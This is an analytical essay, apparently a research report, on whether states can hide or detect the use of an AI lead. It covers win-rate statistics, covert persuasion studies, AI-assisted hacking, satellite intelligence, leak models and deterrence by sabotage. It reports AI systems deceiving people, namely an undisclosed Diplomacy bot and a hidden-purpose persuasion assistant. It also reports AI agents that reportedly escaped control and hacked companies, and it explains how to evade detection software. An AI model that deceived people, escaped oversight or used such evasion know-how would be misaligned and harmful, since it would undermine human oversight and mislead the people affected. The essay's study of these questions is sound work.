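The *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim* illustrate a problem with any hidden advantage. A leader that uses the advantage often enough to matter will win more often than its rivals would expect, and they can detect this by counting its wins.

Suppose two sides compete repeatedly and each normally wins half the time. One of them acquires an AI that raises its win rate to 60 percent. After 20 contests it will have won about 12, but a side with no advantage wins at least that many a quarter of the time. After 100 contests it will have won about 60, which luck alone would produce only about 3 percent of the time. The number of contests an observer needs is roughly

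contests = [(1.64 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

where p is the true win rate. The 1.64 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the observer an 80 percent chance of catching a real advantage. For a win rate of 60 percent, the answer is about 150. An observer who watches a thousand companies would wrongly suspect 50 of them at this standard. Replacing 1.64 with 3.09 reduces that to one, but requires more data.

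| True win rate | Contests needed, 5 percent false alarms | Contests needed, 0.1 percent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 36 | 93 |
| 60 percent | 150 | 380 |
| 55 percent | 620 | 1,540 |
| 51 percent | 15,500 | 38,600 |

The leader can delay discovery by using the AI less often. If it uses the AI in only one contest out of three, its overall win rate is 53.3 percent, and the observer needs about 1,400 contests to detect the advantage instead of 150. By then the leader has about 46 extra wins, compared with 15 if it had used the AI every time. Restraint therefore triples the leader's gains before discovery, but they take nine times as long to accumulate. That suits a patient leader far better than one that expects rivals to catch up within a year.

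The observer rarely knows the normal win rate. Estimating it from past results takes about 300 contests from before the change and 300 from after it. Even a clear rise doesn't show that AI caused it, because the winner may have hired better people or faced weaker opponents.

### Deals that look like good judgment

These numbers favor the leader most in planning and negotiation. An AI might predict the lowest price a seller will accept, or find the month in which a rival government is least able to withstand a dispute. Governments don't conclude 150 comparable treaties with each other in a generation, so even an edge in every one would never produce a convincing pattern. A company with thousands of suppliers could sign more than 150 contracts in a week, but each supplier sees only its own, so someone would have to collect them all to notice a pattern.

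The other side may not realize that it is negotiating with an AI. In 2022, researchers at Meta entered an AI called Cicero in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances through private messages. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Cicero played 40 games with 82 people, who did not know that an AI was taking part. Its average score was more than double theirs. After one game, a player mentioned suspecting that an account might be a bot, but the others didn't follow it up. The game is much simpler than real diplomacy, and the players had no reason to look for a machine. On the other hand, Cicero is four years old, and a government would normally use its AI through a human negotiator.

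Rivals can't tell from a good plan alone whether people or an AI wrote it. They would therefore probably learn of an AI that writes plans from somebody who had worked with it, or from a stolen planning document.

### Open and hidden persuasion

AI is already better at open persuasion than the best human persuaders that researchers could recruit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In one experiment, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to persuade people of policy positions the debaters had researched in advance. They raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising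 money for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage came largely from how much information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI would have to keep to the same limits to pass as a person online. It would lose its advantage over a champion debater in each conversation, but its owner could run thousands of conversations at once.

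People in these experiments knew which issue they would discuss. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot hides its purpose. They built an assistant and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. At the end, some of the other participants had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

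The hidden campaign moved support by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point change is within the margin of error, although a more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect. The main difficulty was that the assistant rarely found an opening to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Its brief remarks were also weak, since users who were likely to hear more of them did not change their minds more.

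Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, which told it to be restrained. A company that also trained its model to persuade might achieve more, but it would have more to hide. Users still rated the restrained assistant 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale of "trying to persuade". The researchers could detect this difference by comparing about 2,000 people's answers, but it was too small for any single user to notice.

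Opinion polls would be almost useless for finding a campaign of this kind. Pollsters usually question about a thousand people, but they would need about 40,000 in each of two polls to reliably detect a one-point shift between them. Public opinion also moves that much for many other reasons. Auditors would do better to use the method Velez and colleagues recommend, which is to ask a chatbot the same questions regularly and check whether its answers become more political. This would also settle the attribution, because the slanted text comes from the AI itself. When xAI's chatbot Grok began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers about baseball in May 2025, users noticed right away.

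An audit works only if the auditors receive the same answers as the targets. If a company slanted its chatbot's answers only for a few hundred officials and journalists, auditors using test accounts would see nothing unusual. To detect the slant, the targets would have to save their conversations and compare them with other people's.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence that AI persuasion works outside studies. The lack of such evidence is a good reason to doubt large effects, since a 21-point swing across a whole electorate would show up in any poll, but it is hardly any reason to doubt one-point effects, which could still decide a close election.

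### Intruders in the network

Cyber operations leave more evidence, because the victim's computers record some of what the intruder does. AI helps attackers find flaws, write tools and search what they steal.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes the best-known figures on how long intruders go unnoticed. *M-Trends 2025* reports a median of 11 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2024, down from 416 in 2011. Part of the drop comes from ransomware, since criminals who lock a company's files and demand money reveal their presence. The median was 5 days when the attackers revealed themselves this way and 26 days when an outsider, such as the police, warned the victim.

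Spies stay much longer. In September 2025 Google reported that intruders who used a hidden program called Brickstorm to enter American law firms and technology companies had been inside for an average of 393 days. That was often longer than the victims kept the records that would have shown how the intruders got in. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found, so the true averages are higher.

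Mass attacks become visible much sooner than careful intrusions. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. They used known methods, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. The agency announced the pattern within three months, while the average Brickstorm victim took more than a year to find an intruder. A state with an AI lead could make only a few careful intrusions, which would add almost nothing to the totals the agency watches.

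The speed and persistence of a cyberattack suggest automation, but a large team with good scripts can produce similar records. The clearest attribution to AI so far came from the model's supplier. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about thirty organizations, and estimated that the AI was doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic could see this in its records of the group's usage. If a state runs its own model on its own chips, no outside supplier has such records.

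## Does AI-assisted open-source intelligence make concealment harder?

Open-source intelligence is the analysis of information that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as commercial satellite images, trade data and company records. Much of this information goes unexamined because there are too few analysts. For example, the first shelters at Yumen appeared in Planet's daily images for more than a year before anyone outside government noticed them.

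AI can read far more of this material. It can scan images of a whole region, compare permits and company registers in different languages, and pick unusual shipments out of customs records, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's software did when it drew fifty leads from four million records. It also makes follow-up faster. In the invented country with three hidden projects, a single test wrongly flagged about 3,000 buildings. An analyst who spent an hour on each would need a year and a half, but a thousand AI agents could finish in an afternoon. The agents would need new evidence, such as a permit or a purchase, rather than a second look at the same picture.

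### Known objects and new ones

Software is best at finding things that analysts can already describe. Aircraft are easy to find because of their distinctive shape. A detector in *Efficient Few-Shot Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) found nearly all the aircraft in its test images with few false alarms.

A high hit rate can be worthless, though, if the false alarm rate is also high. *From YOLO to VLMs* (2025) tested general-purpose AI models on images of wastewater plants in the Middle East and North Africa. One small open model, Llama 3.2, found 90 percent of the plants without having seen any examples. But it also flagged 88 percent of the images without a plant (1,060 of 1,208), so its alarms were almost no help in telling the two apart. About half its alarms were correct, but only because half the test images contained plants. The model dates from 2024, and current ones should do much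 better.

Construction is harder to recognize because it changes from one image to the next. *Smartflow* (2025) describes a system that, given only a region and a time frame, selects images from several kinds of satellite and estimates how likely heavy construction is at each pixel on each date. The paper's examples from Florida and New Zealand look promising but do not establish an error rate.

False alarms are a serious problem when software searches a large area. *Remote Sensing Change Detection via Weak Temporal Supervision* (2026) compared methods on 55 square kilometers of Lille, France, one-twentieth the area of the silo field at Yumen. An existing model seemed to find real construction and demolition, but with "an overwhelming number of false positives". The paper's new method gave fewer false alarms but missed more changes.

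Even a perfect construction detector would flag ordinary new buildings, such as supermarkets. Comparing the results with permits should help, but there is little evidence yet of how well this works. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) reports a score of 0.754 for finding changed pixels in a standard set of images, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. The researchers did not test their method against any planning records.

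Software can find things nobody has described to it by learning what a place normally looks like and flagging whatever differs. *SHAZAM* (2025) does this for environmental hazards and accounts for seasonal changes. In one test it caught every hazardous image but also flagged ordinary changes in the landscape. A competing method had few false alarms but missed most of the hazards.

Somebody still has to identify whatever looks unusual. Software trained on the domes at Yumen could probably have found the field at Hami within days instead of weeks, but it might have missed the round domes at Ordos.

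### Joining weak signs

A ship's track shows where it docked but not what it loaded. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Enabling Iran* (2026) describes a March 2026 Washington Post investigation of two Iranian ships that had left a chemical terminal in Zhuhai, China. The Post combined shipping data, satellite images and expert analysis, and concluded that the ships were probably carrying sodium perchlorate, an ingredient of solid rocket fuel. AI could attempt the same analysis for every ship leaving any port.

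Some of the best evidence is not public. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how to detect AI systems operating outside human control, interviewing 14 experts and rating 12 kinds of trace.

| Trace | How feasible to collect | How valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an AI that users post online | High | High |
| An AI doing far more than its task requires | High | High |
| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
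| Public code repositories | High | Medium |
| Network traffic to the companies that run advanced models | Medium | High |
| Activity that never pauses, as a person's would | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate |

The ratings are judgments, since there was no confirmed case to test them on. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources can supplement private records but can't detect such a system in real time or with high confidence.

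### MizarVision and the bases in the Gulf

MizarVision, a small company in Hangzhou founded in 2021, uses AI to label military equipment in satellite images but has no satellites of its own. In the week before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, it posted labeled images of Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia at least six times (Zwartz and Calderwood, 2026, *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran*). The February 24 post showed the positions of Patriot air defense systems, and the February 27 post showed dozens of aircraft. Less than 48 hours later, Iran struck the base and fatally wounded an American service member.

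MizarVision also counted aircraft at bases in Israel and Qatar and followed two American carrier groups, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*. *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence* (Villanueva, 2026) explains that the labels matter because interpreting a raw image takes expertise, and the labels provide much of that interpretation.

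A source in the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Zwartz and Calderwood that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were monitoring the posts and that equipment MizarVision had identified "clearly became targets". In April the chairman of the House Select Committee on China alleged that MizarVision had published the exact types of aircraft that Iran later destroyed. China's foreign ministry called the use of such images "a routine market practice".

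On May 8 the US government sanctioned MizarVision and two other Chinese companies. In *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026), the State Department accuses The Earth Eye of providing satellite images to Iran, and Chang Guang of taking images that Iran had requested. It accuses MizarVision only of publishing "open-source images" of US military activity, though it classes this as assistance to Iran. Liu reports in *Chinese company that tracked US bombers over Iran wears sanctions with pride* that MizarVision put a screenshot of the sanctions notice in a recruitment advertisement.

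Nothing public proves that Iran chose any target because of MizarVision's posts. Iran would already have known about a large American base in Saudi Arabia, so a strike on it soon after a post is weak evidence that the post mattered. Strikes on particular aircraft are stronger evidence that Iran had recent images, but those images could have come from another source. The Financial Times reported, based on leaked Iranian documents, that the Revolutionary Guards had secretly acquired a Chinese-built satellite and used it to watch American bases, which China denied. In September, US officials said that Iran had obtained high-resolution images from Chinese sources before a strike that killed three American soldiers in Jordan, according to Ynet's *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026). The officials did not allege that Beijing was directly involved.

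Some observers also wrongly thought that Chinese satellites had taken MizarVision's pictures. The newsletter Pekingnology (2026) describes how Hu Bo of Peking University compared the images' timing and geometry with satellite orbits, and their sharpness with what Chinese satellites could achieve. He concluded that American and European satellites had taken them. The House committee later checked when four Airbus satellites could have photographed the base in daylight, and called Airbus the most plausible source. That check shows Airbus had the opportunity but doesn't prove that it supplied the pictures.

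MizarVision was looking for familiar aircraft at known bases, which is the kind of search software does best. The company claims to have tracked the American buildup before the capture of Venezuela's president "months in advance". Yet analysts told the Inquirer that the operation surprised Beijing. Either the company exaggerated, or it saw the forces and nobody drew the right conclusion.

### Decoys, fakes and floods

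The simplest way to mislead image software is to show it a decoy. A program that recognizes aircraft by shape may count an inflatable one as real. Decoys can protect a force that everyone knows exists by hiding which targets are real. They are less useful for hiding a secret factory, because a fake factory might lead analysts to search the area.

Ships can instead be hidden by corrupting the position data they report. During the Iran war, interference with satellite navigation affected about 1,100 vessels near the Strait of Hormuz in two months, according to The Space Review. Some reported false positions, which would confuse any program that matches ships to ports. But radar satellites can still detect the ships, and interference on that scale is easy to notice.

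AI also makes it easy to fabricate evidence. The German broadcaster DW found that a video of Chinese robot soldiers was fake. A rifle's magazine vanished between frames, and a man's hand merged with his radio. Better models will make fewer such mistakes. Fake satellite images are harder to pass off, because a real satellite must have been overhead at the stated time and other companies' images must show the same buildings. A fake permit or invoice is easier to pass off, unless the analyst can check it with the office or company that supposedly issued it.

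A hider could also bury true reports among false ones. Suppose analysts receive 1,000 tips, 20 of them about a real hidden site, and have time to check 500. On average, they will check 10 of the real ones. If the hider adds 9,000 convincing fakes, that average falls to one. AI that let analysts check ten times as many tips would bring it back to 10.

Analysts already have plenty of false material to sort through. Chinese authorities removed more than 98,000 social media accounts for posting unlabeled AI-generated content, according to the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) describes an account that invented a story about a soldier's pregnant widow to attract readers. Foreign analysts may have to read such stories, even though the account's owner was probably not trying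 to fool them.

The best way to hide a project is to leave fewer traces. If AI replaces most of the specialists and simulations replace some of the equipment, watchers have fewer job moves and purchases to find, however good their software is.

### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, built a mathematical model of this contest for secret nuclear weapons programs. It gives the ability to hide a program a score of 20 today and the ability to detect one a score of 50. The model then calculates

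gap = hiding score − detection score

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The 0.10 means that a program always has at least a 10 percent chance of discovery. The chance is 98 percent when hiding is 10 points behind detection and 12 percent when it is 10 points ahead, so the results depend mostly on when hiding overtakes detection.

In the model, the hiding score rises smoothly toward a limit of 120, quickly at first and then more slowly. Detection improves in jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade it after crises. Ordinary upgrades add 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. A major investment program, which Allison and Herzog call a "moonshot", adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, and makes detection more sensitive to the gap. On average, states start one secret program every 20 years.

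The table gives their estimates of the chance that at least one program goes undetected within ten years. The overtaking times follow from their equations.

| Initial doubling time of hiding ability | Hiding overtakes detection: ordinary upgrades | With major investment | Chance of an undetected program: ordinary upgrades | With major investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 6.3 years | 10.3 years | 16% | 0.3% |
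| 25 months | 4.4 years | 7.2 years | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.4 years | 33% | 32% |

In the fastest scenario, the investment delays the overtaking by only four months. In another version of the model, up to four times as many states try once hiding is far ahead. The chance in the fastest scenario then rises to 76 percent without the investment, or 59 percent with it.

The growth rates are the weakest part of the model. Allison and Herzog based the 36-month figure on the spread of technologies such as 3D printing, the 25-month figure on computer chips and the time between two OpenAI models, and the 7-month figure on a trend in AI capabilities. None of these measures how well a state can hide a uranium plant, which still needs material and equipment however good the state's AI is. Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organize the problem, not as a forecast.

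In the slowest scenario, the risk looks close to zero because the model stops at ten years. With major investment, detection reaches a score of only 82, while hiding can rise to 120, so hiding always overtakes detection eventually. In the slowest scenario, this happens about four months after the cutoff.

Detection may also start to improve steadily rather than in occasional jumps. Companies like MizarVision, a start-up that uses commercial images and AI, don't have to wait for a crisis or an international agreement to improve it. Detection starts ahead of hiding, so if both improved at the same rate, it would stay ahead until it reached some limit of its own.

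### The leader as watcher and hider

A leader's better AI gives it little advantage in finding ordinary aircraft, since a follower eight months behind can find them too. It should help more with identifying unfamiliar objects and connecting scattered records. But better AI can't supply missing data, such as meter readings from another country, and a leader with its own satellites and intercepted communications may learn more from those than from its models. In the Iran war, the American Maven system combined radar signals, images and communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Much of that was information a company like MizarVision could not buy.

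To hide a project, the leader can probably replace more specialists with AI than a follower could. It can also run pictures of a planned site through the best detection software and change the design until the software stops flagging it. Neither method can hide a gigawatt data center or a shipyard. So AI probably helps the leader more with watching when its rivals are building large physical projects, and more with hiding when its own project is mostly software and research.

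Analysts can also run better models over archived images later, so a disguised building that escapes notice in 2026 may be found in 2028. This risk is serious for a project that needs ten years of secrecy, but much smaller for a project that needs only one year.

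## Does converting a lead faster make discovery more likely?

A state that converts its AI lead quickly gives outsiders less time to find the project, but usually more to notice while it lasts. To compare the two effects, we need the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that outsiders discover an activity that is still hidden. At a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, they have roughly a 10 percent chance of finding a project in its first year and, if they fail, roughly the same chance in the second. Over any period,

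chance of staying hidden until time t = e^(−H)

where H is the hazard rate summed over the time up to t. Ten years at 0.1 gives H = 1 and a 37 percent chance of secrecy. For comparison, the public took about eight months on average to find China's three silo fields, which corresponds to a hazard rate of about 1.5 a year. At that rate, only 22 percent of projects would stay hidden for a year. The average leaves out projects that nobody has found, so the rate for all secret projects is presumably lower.

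Now suppose a project must produce a total amount W, such as a number of drones, at a yearly rate r. It takes W ÷ r years. If the hazard rate depends on speed as

hazard rate = h × r^b

then

H = h × r^b × (W ÷ r) = h × W × r^(b − 1)

The exponent b measures how strongly the hazard rate rises with speed. If b is below 1, doubling the speed halves the time but less than doubles the hazard rate, so total exposure falls. If b is above 1, exposure rises. The table uses invented values, h = 0.1 and W = 10.

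| Rate r | Duration | Chance of secrecy if b = 0.5 | If b = 1 | If b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 5 years | 49% | 37% | 24% |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 61% | 37% | 14% |

This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real project, but we can often guess whether b is above or below 1.

### Where haste helps and where it hurts

Research, planning and software development inside an existing data center probably have a b well below 1. If better AI finishes the work in a quarter of the time, the building looks the same and about as many people know about the work, so outsiders have less time to discover it. A single construction site may be similar, because satellites pass over it fewer times if it is finished sooner. Building four identical factories at once instead of one after another gives b = 1, because outsiders have four times as many sites to find but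 a quarter of the time to find them.

Converting a lead faster makes discovery more likely when the project is hidden within normal variation. A buyer who takes 1 percent of the world's precision gears each year for four years may go unnoticed, but one who takes 4 percent in a single year could cause shortages and higher prices. Speed also exposes a leader who uses AI to win contests more often than chance would allow. The number of contests an observer needs to detect the leader's edge falls with the square of that edge, so the hazard rate rises with the square of how often the leader uses the AI, and b is about 2. With the invented numbers above, going four times as fast would then cut the chance of secrecy from 37 percent to 2 percent. Speed probably also makes cyber operations more likely to be discovered, since mass attacks attract attention much sooner than a few careful intrusions.

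Many projects have both kinds of exposure. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.08 + 0.02 × r², where the first term comes from people who know the secret and the second from unusual purchases. The chance of staying secret is 37 percent at r = 1, 45 percent at r = 2 and 37 percent at r = 4. Secrecy is most likely at the speed where the two terms are equal, which here is r = 2.

The hazard rate can also jump after one project is discovered. Researchers found two more silo fields within six weeks of the discovery of the one at Yumen. A state with several similar projects therefore has a reason to finish all of them before anyone discovers any of them.

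### How many people can keep a secret?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modeled a secret that any one of N people could reveal, on purpose or by accident. If each has a small chance p of doing so in a given year,

hazard rate = 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about p × N for small groups

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by then.

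| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest figure, about four leaks per million person-years. At that rate, to keep the chance of a leak below 5 percent, a group can have at most about 2,500 members over five years, or about 1,250 over ten. At the FBI's rate, the limits would be about 42 members over five years and 21 over ten.

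Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, which makes people look worse at keeping them than they are. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions, although few employees may have known the secret, which makes people look better at keeping secrets. If only 1,000 of the National Security Agency's 30,000 employees knew about PRISM, the leak rate was 30 times higher than Grimes estimated. The Tuskegee study was also hardly a secret, since researchers published its results in medical journals.

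The formula also fails for very large groups, because it can never give a hazard rate above 1 per unit of time. Grimes calculated in 2016 that 714,000 drug company employees hiding a cancer cure would have a 95 percent chance of exposure after 3.17 years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) gives 45 weeks for 887,000 employees. Most of the difference comes from measuring time in weeks instead of years. In the original paper, the chance of exposure also fell as members of the group died, which is impossible because nobody can take back a leak. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this by summing the hazard over time, as in the formula at the start of this section.

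Ultra, the Allied codebreaking secret, provides a rough check on these leak rates. If 10,000 people kept it for 30 years, their chance of success was about 30 percent at the lowest rate and practically zero at the FBI's. So the low rate is possible, at least for people who believe in what they are protecting. Ross adds in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that such arguments can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members.

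### What changes when AI replaces staff

If people do the work, speed makes little difference to the risk of leaks. A project that needs 10,000 person-years can employ 1,000 people for ten years or 4,000 for two and a half. Either way, the chance of a leak during the work is about 4 percent at Grimes's lowest rate and 91 percent at his highest. The faster version is somewhat riskier if the secret has to last beyond the end of the work, because more people know it.

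If AI does the extra work, the staff doesn't have to grow. Suppose a project would take 200 people ten years, but better AI lets the same 200 finish in two and a half years. The project then uses 500 person-years instead of 2,000, and at the FBI's leak rate its chance of avoiding a leak rises from 61 to 88 percent. Cutting the staff as well would reduce the risk further, though each remaining person would probably know more of the secret.

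AI systems can also expose a project. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* how AI agents at OpenAI broke loose in May 2026, soon reached the internet and began hacking other companies in July. If a secret project's agents did this, their victims could learn of the project. Grimes's model fits this risk poorly because it treats leaks as independent. Thousands of copies of one AI model may behave the same way, so if one copy would reveal the project in some situation, the others probably would too.

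### When discovery comes too late

A secret has to last only until rivals can no longer do anything about it. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady, who argues that many conspiracies succeed with temporary and imperfect secrecy. For a conversion project, the warning time matters relative to the response time, which is how long rivals need to stop or match the project after they discover it. Response times vary a lot. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor within months of identifying it, but a rival that had to build its own drone factories might need years.

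If rivals need two years to respond, a ten-year project must stay hidden for eight years, while a project that takes two and a half years must stay hidden for only six months. The next table uses the same invented values as the first one.

| Rate r | Must stay hidden for | Chance of staying hidden long enough if b = 0.5 | If b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 years | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 3 years | 65% | 43% |
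| 4 | 6 months | 90% | 67% |

With b = 1.5, running the project four times as fast makes rivals more likely to discover it before it is finished, but less likely to discover it in time to respond. A project that took less than two years could succeed even if rivals knew about it from the first day.

The advantage disappears if rivals can respond quickly. With a response time of six months and b = 1.5, the slow project has a 39 percent chance of staying hidden long enough, and the fast one only 20 percent. Moving fast can therefore be a bad strategy against a rival that has already prepared its response, for example by planning a cyberattack.

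Very slow projects are also risky, because a long training run can lose to one that starts later with better chips. The public already takes as long to detect some developments as a fast project might need to finish. For example, outsiders learned the rough size of Anthropic's research speed-up about 11 months after it probably began. An intelligence service might have known sooner, but it would still have needed time to decide what to do.

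### Attacking a state that isn't arming

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models what happens when a state can arm in secret. New weapons take time to change the balance of power, so a rival that sees them coming can attack first. If the rival can see everything, the threat of such an attack deters the state from arming, and there is peace. If the state can arm undetected, it may be tempted to finish before the rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

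A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A weapon is worth 10 to the state that builds it and costs 1 to build. If the rival discovers the project in time, it attacks, which costs the state another 10 and destroys the weapon. If q is the chance of discovery in time, and the rival attacks only when it has proof,

average gain from arming = 10 × (1 − q) − 10 × q − 1 = 9 − 20q

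Arming is worthwhile if q, the chance that rivals discover the project in time, is below 45 percent. In the table above, with b = 1.5, rivals have a 55 percent chance of discovering the slow project in time, which is enough to deter the state, but only a 33 percent chance of discovering the fast one in time, which is not. A state that learns to convert its lead four times as fast may therefore become much harder to deter.

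The rival has to decide whether to attack without proof that the state is arming. If it would lose 2 by attacking and 10 by facing the finished weapon, it is better off attacking whenever it thinks the chance that the state is arming is above 20 percent. Of attacks launched at that threshold, four out of five hit a state that isn't arming. If better weapons cut the loss from attacking to 1, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and nine out of ten attacks launched there are mistakes. Debs and Monteiro also conclude from their fuller model that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that aren't arming.

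Their example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The political scientist David Lake replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that uncertainty can't explain the war, because nearly everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. He also asked why Saddam Hussein didn't do more to show that he had no such program, and answered that Saddam wanted Iran and potential rebels at home to remain unsure.

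If Lake is right, more information might not have prevented the war, since US agencies interpreted ambiguous purchases, such as the aluminum tubes, to fit what they already believed. A state could misread evidence about an AI project in the same way, especially if its rival hinted at secret capabilities to frighten a third country. Lake also argues that the administration badly underestimated what it would cost to govern Iraq afterward. In the simplified model, a rival that underestimates the cost of an attack will attack on weaker evidence.

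### Deterring AI projects with sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of preventive attack to keep AI powers from trying to dominate each other, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tried would have to expect rivals to disable its project, first by secretly degrading training runs, then by launching open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, and as a last resort by firing missiles at them. Moving data centers deep underground would give little protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the project in the meantime.

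The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large a prize would justify a nuclear first strike:

prize needed = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage if the enemy retaliates, and I is the cost of the attempt. With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must be worth about 12 if π is 90 percent but 910 if π is 10 percent. A state that can be sure of retaliating can therefore afford to wait. In a race to build AI that matches or exceeds people, the paper argues, the loser would have no such second strike. It would be dominated by the winner or, if the winner lost control of its AI, share in the disaster. Rivals must therefore act before the project is finished, so they depend on finding it in time.

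Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can reliably judge a rival's AI progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and data centers are unreliable measures because better algorithms can matter as much. The United States might mistake Chinese chip purchases for a bid for dominance when China was only expanding its cloud services, or overlook a new model design that put China far ahead. Faster progress makes this problem worse by shortening the time between the first evidence and the breakthrough. A worried state would have to choose between waiting for better evidence and attacking on the evidence it had, which is the choice in Debs and Monteiro's model. Spying on a rival's laboratory could also provoke the rival, since the spies might steal its methods as well as measure its progress.

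*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises two further objections. The first is that AI takes over research gradually, so a state can keep advancing in small steps without clearly crossing a line. The second is that sabotage may only delay a project, because developers can restart from a saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects but both kept making progress. The essay recommends drawing the line much earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor.

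Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They would draw the line at fully automated AI research, and note that in most projections it would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also think deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without defining one, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. If a state hid or fortified its project despite warnings, rivals could take that as evidence of its intentions.

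The first part of the reply is right but doesn't show that rivals would find a project in time. The second part depends on how long automated research would take, and "months to years" is too wide a range to settle it. Rivals would probably notice and have time to respond if it took three years, but if it took four months, they might not even agree on what they were seeing. Inspections would help most, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could check a site and report only whether it complies, without revealing its secrets. But MIRI points out that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, yet without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

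Better surveillance might not make sabotage easier, either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence over racing, notes that closer monitoring could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. A state that could no longer interfere secretly would have to choose between doing nothing and attacking openly. The paper predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress for a while but not stop it permanently.

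Other proposals rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AI takes. In the simplified model, a state that would lose 2 by attacking has reason to attack only if the chance that its rival is arming exceeds 20 percent. If such preparations cut the harm from the rival's finished weapon from 10 to 5, that threshold would rise to 40 percent. The preparations would also help against a project that nobody had discovered.
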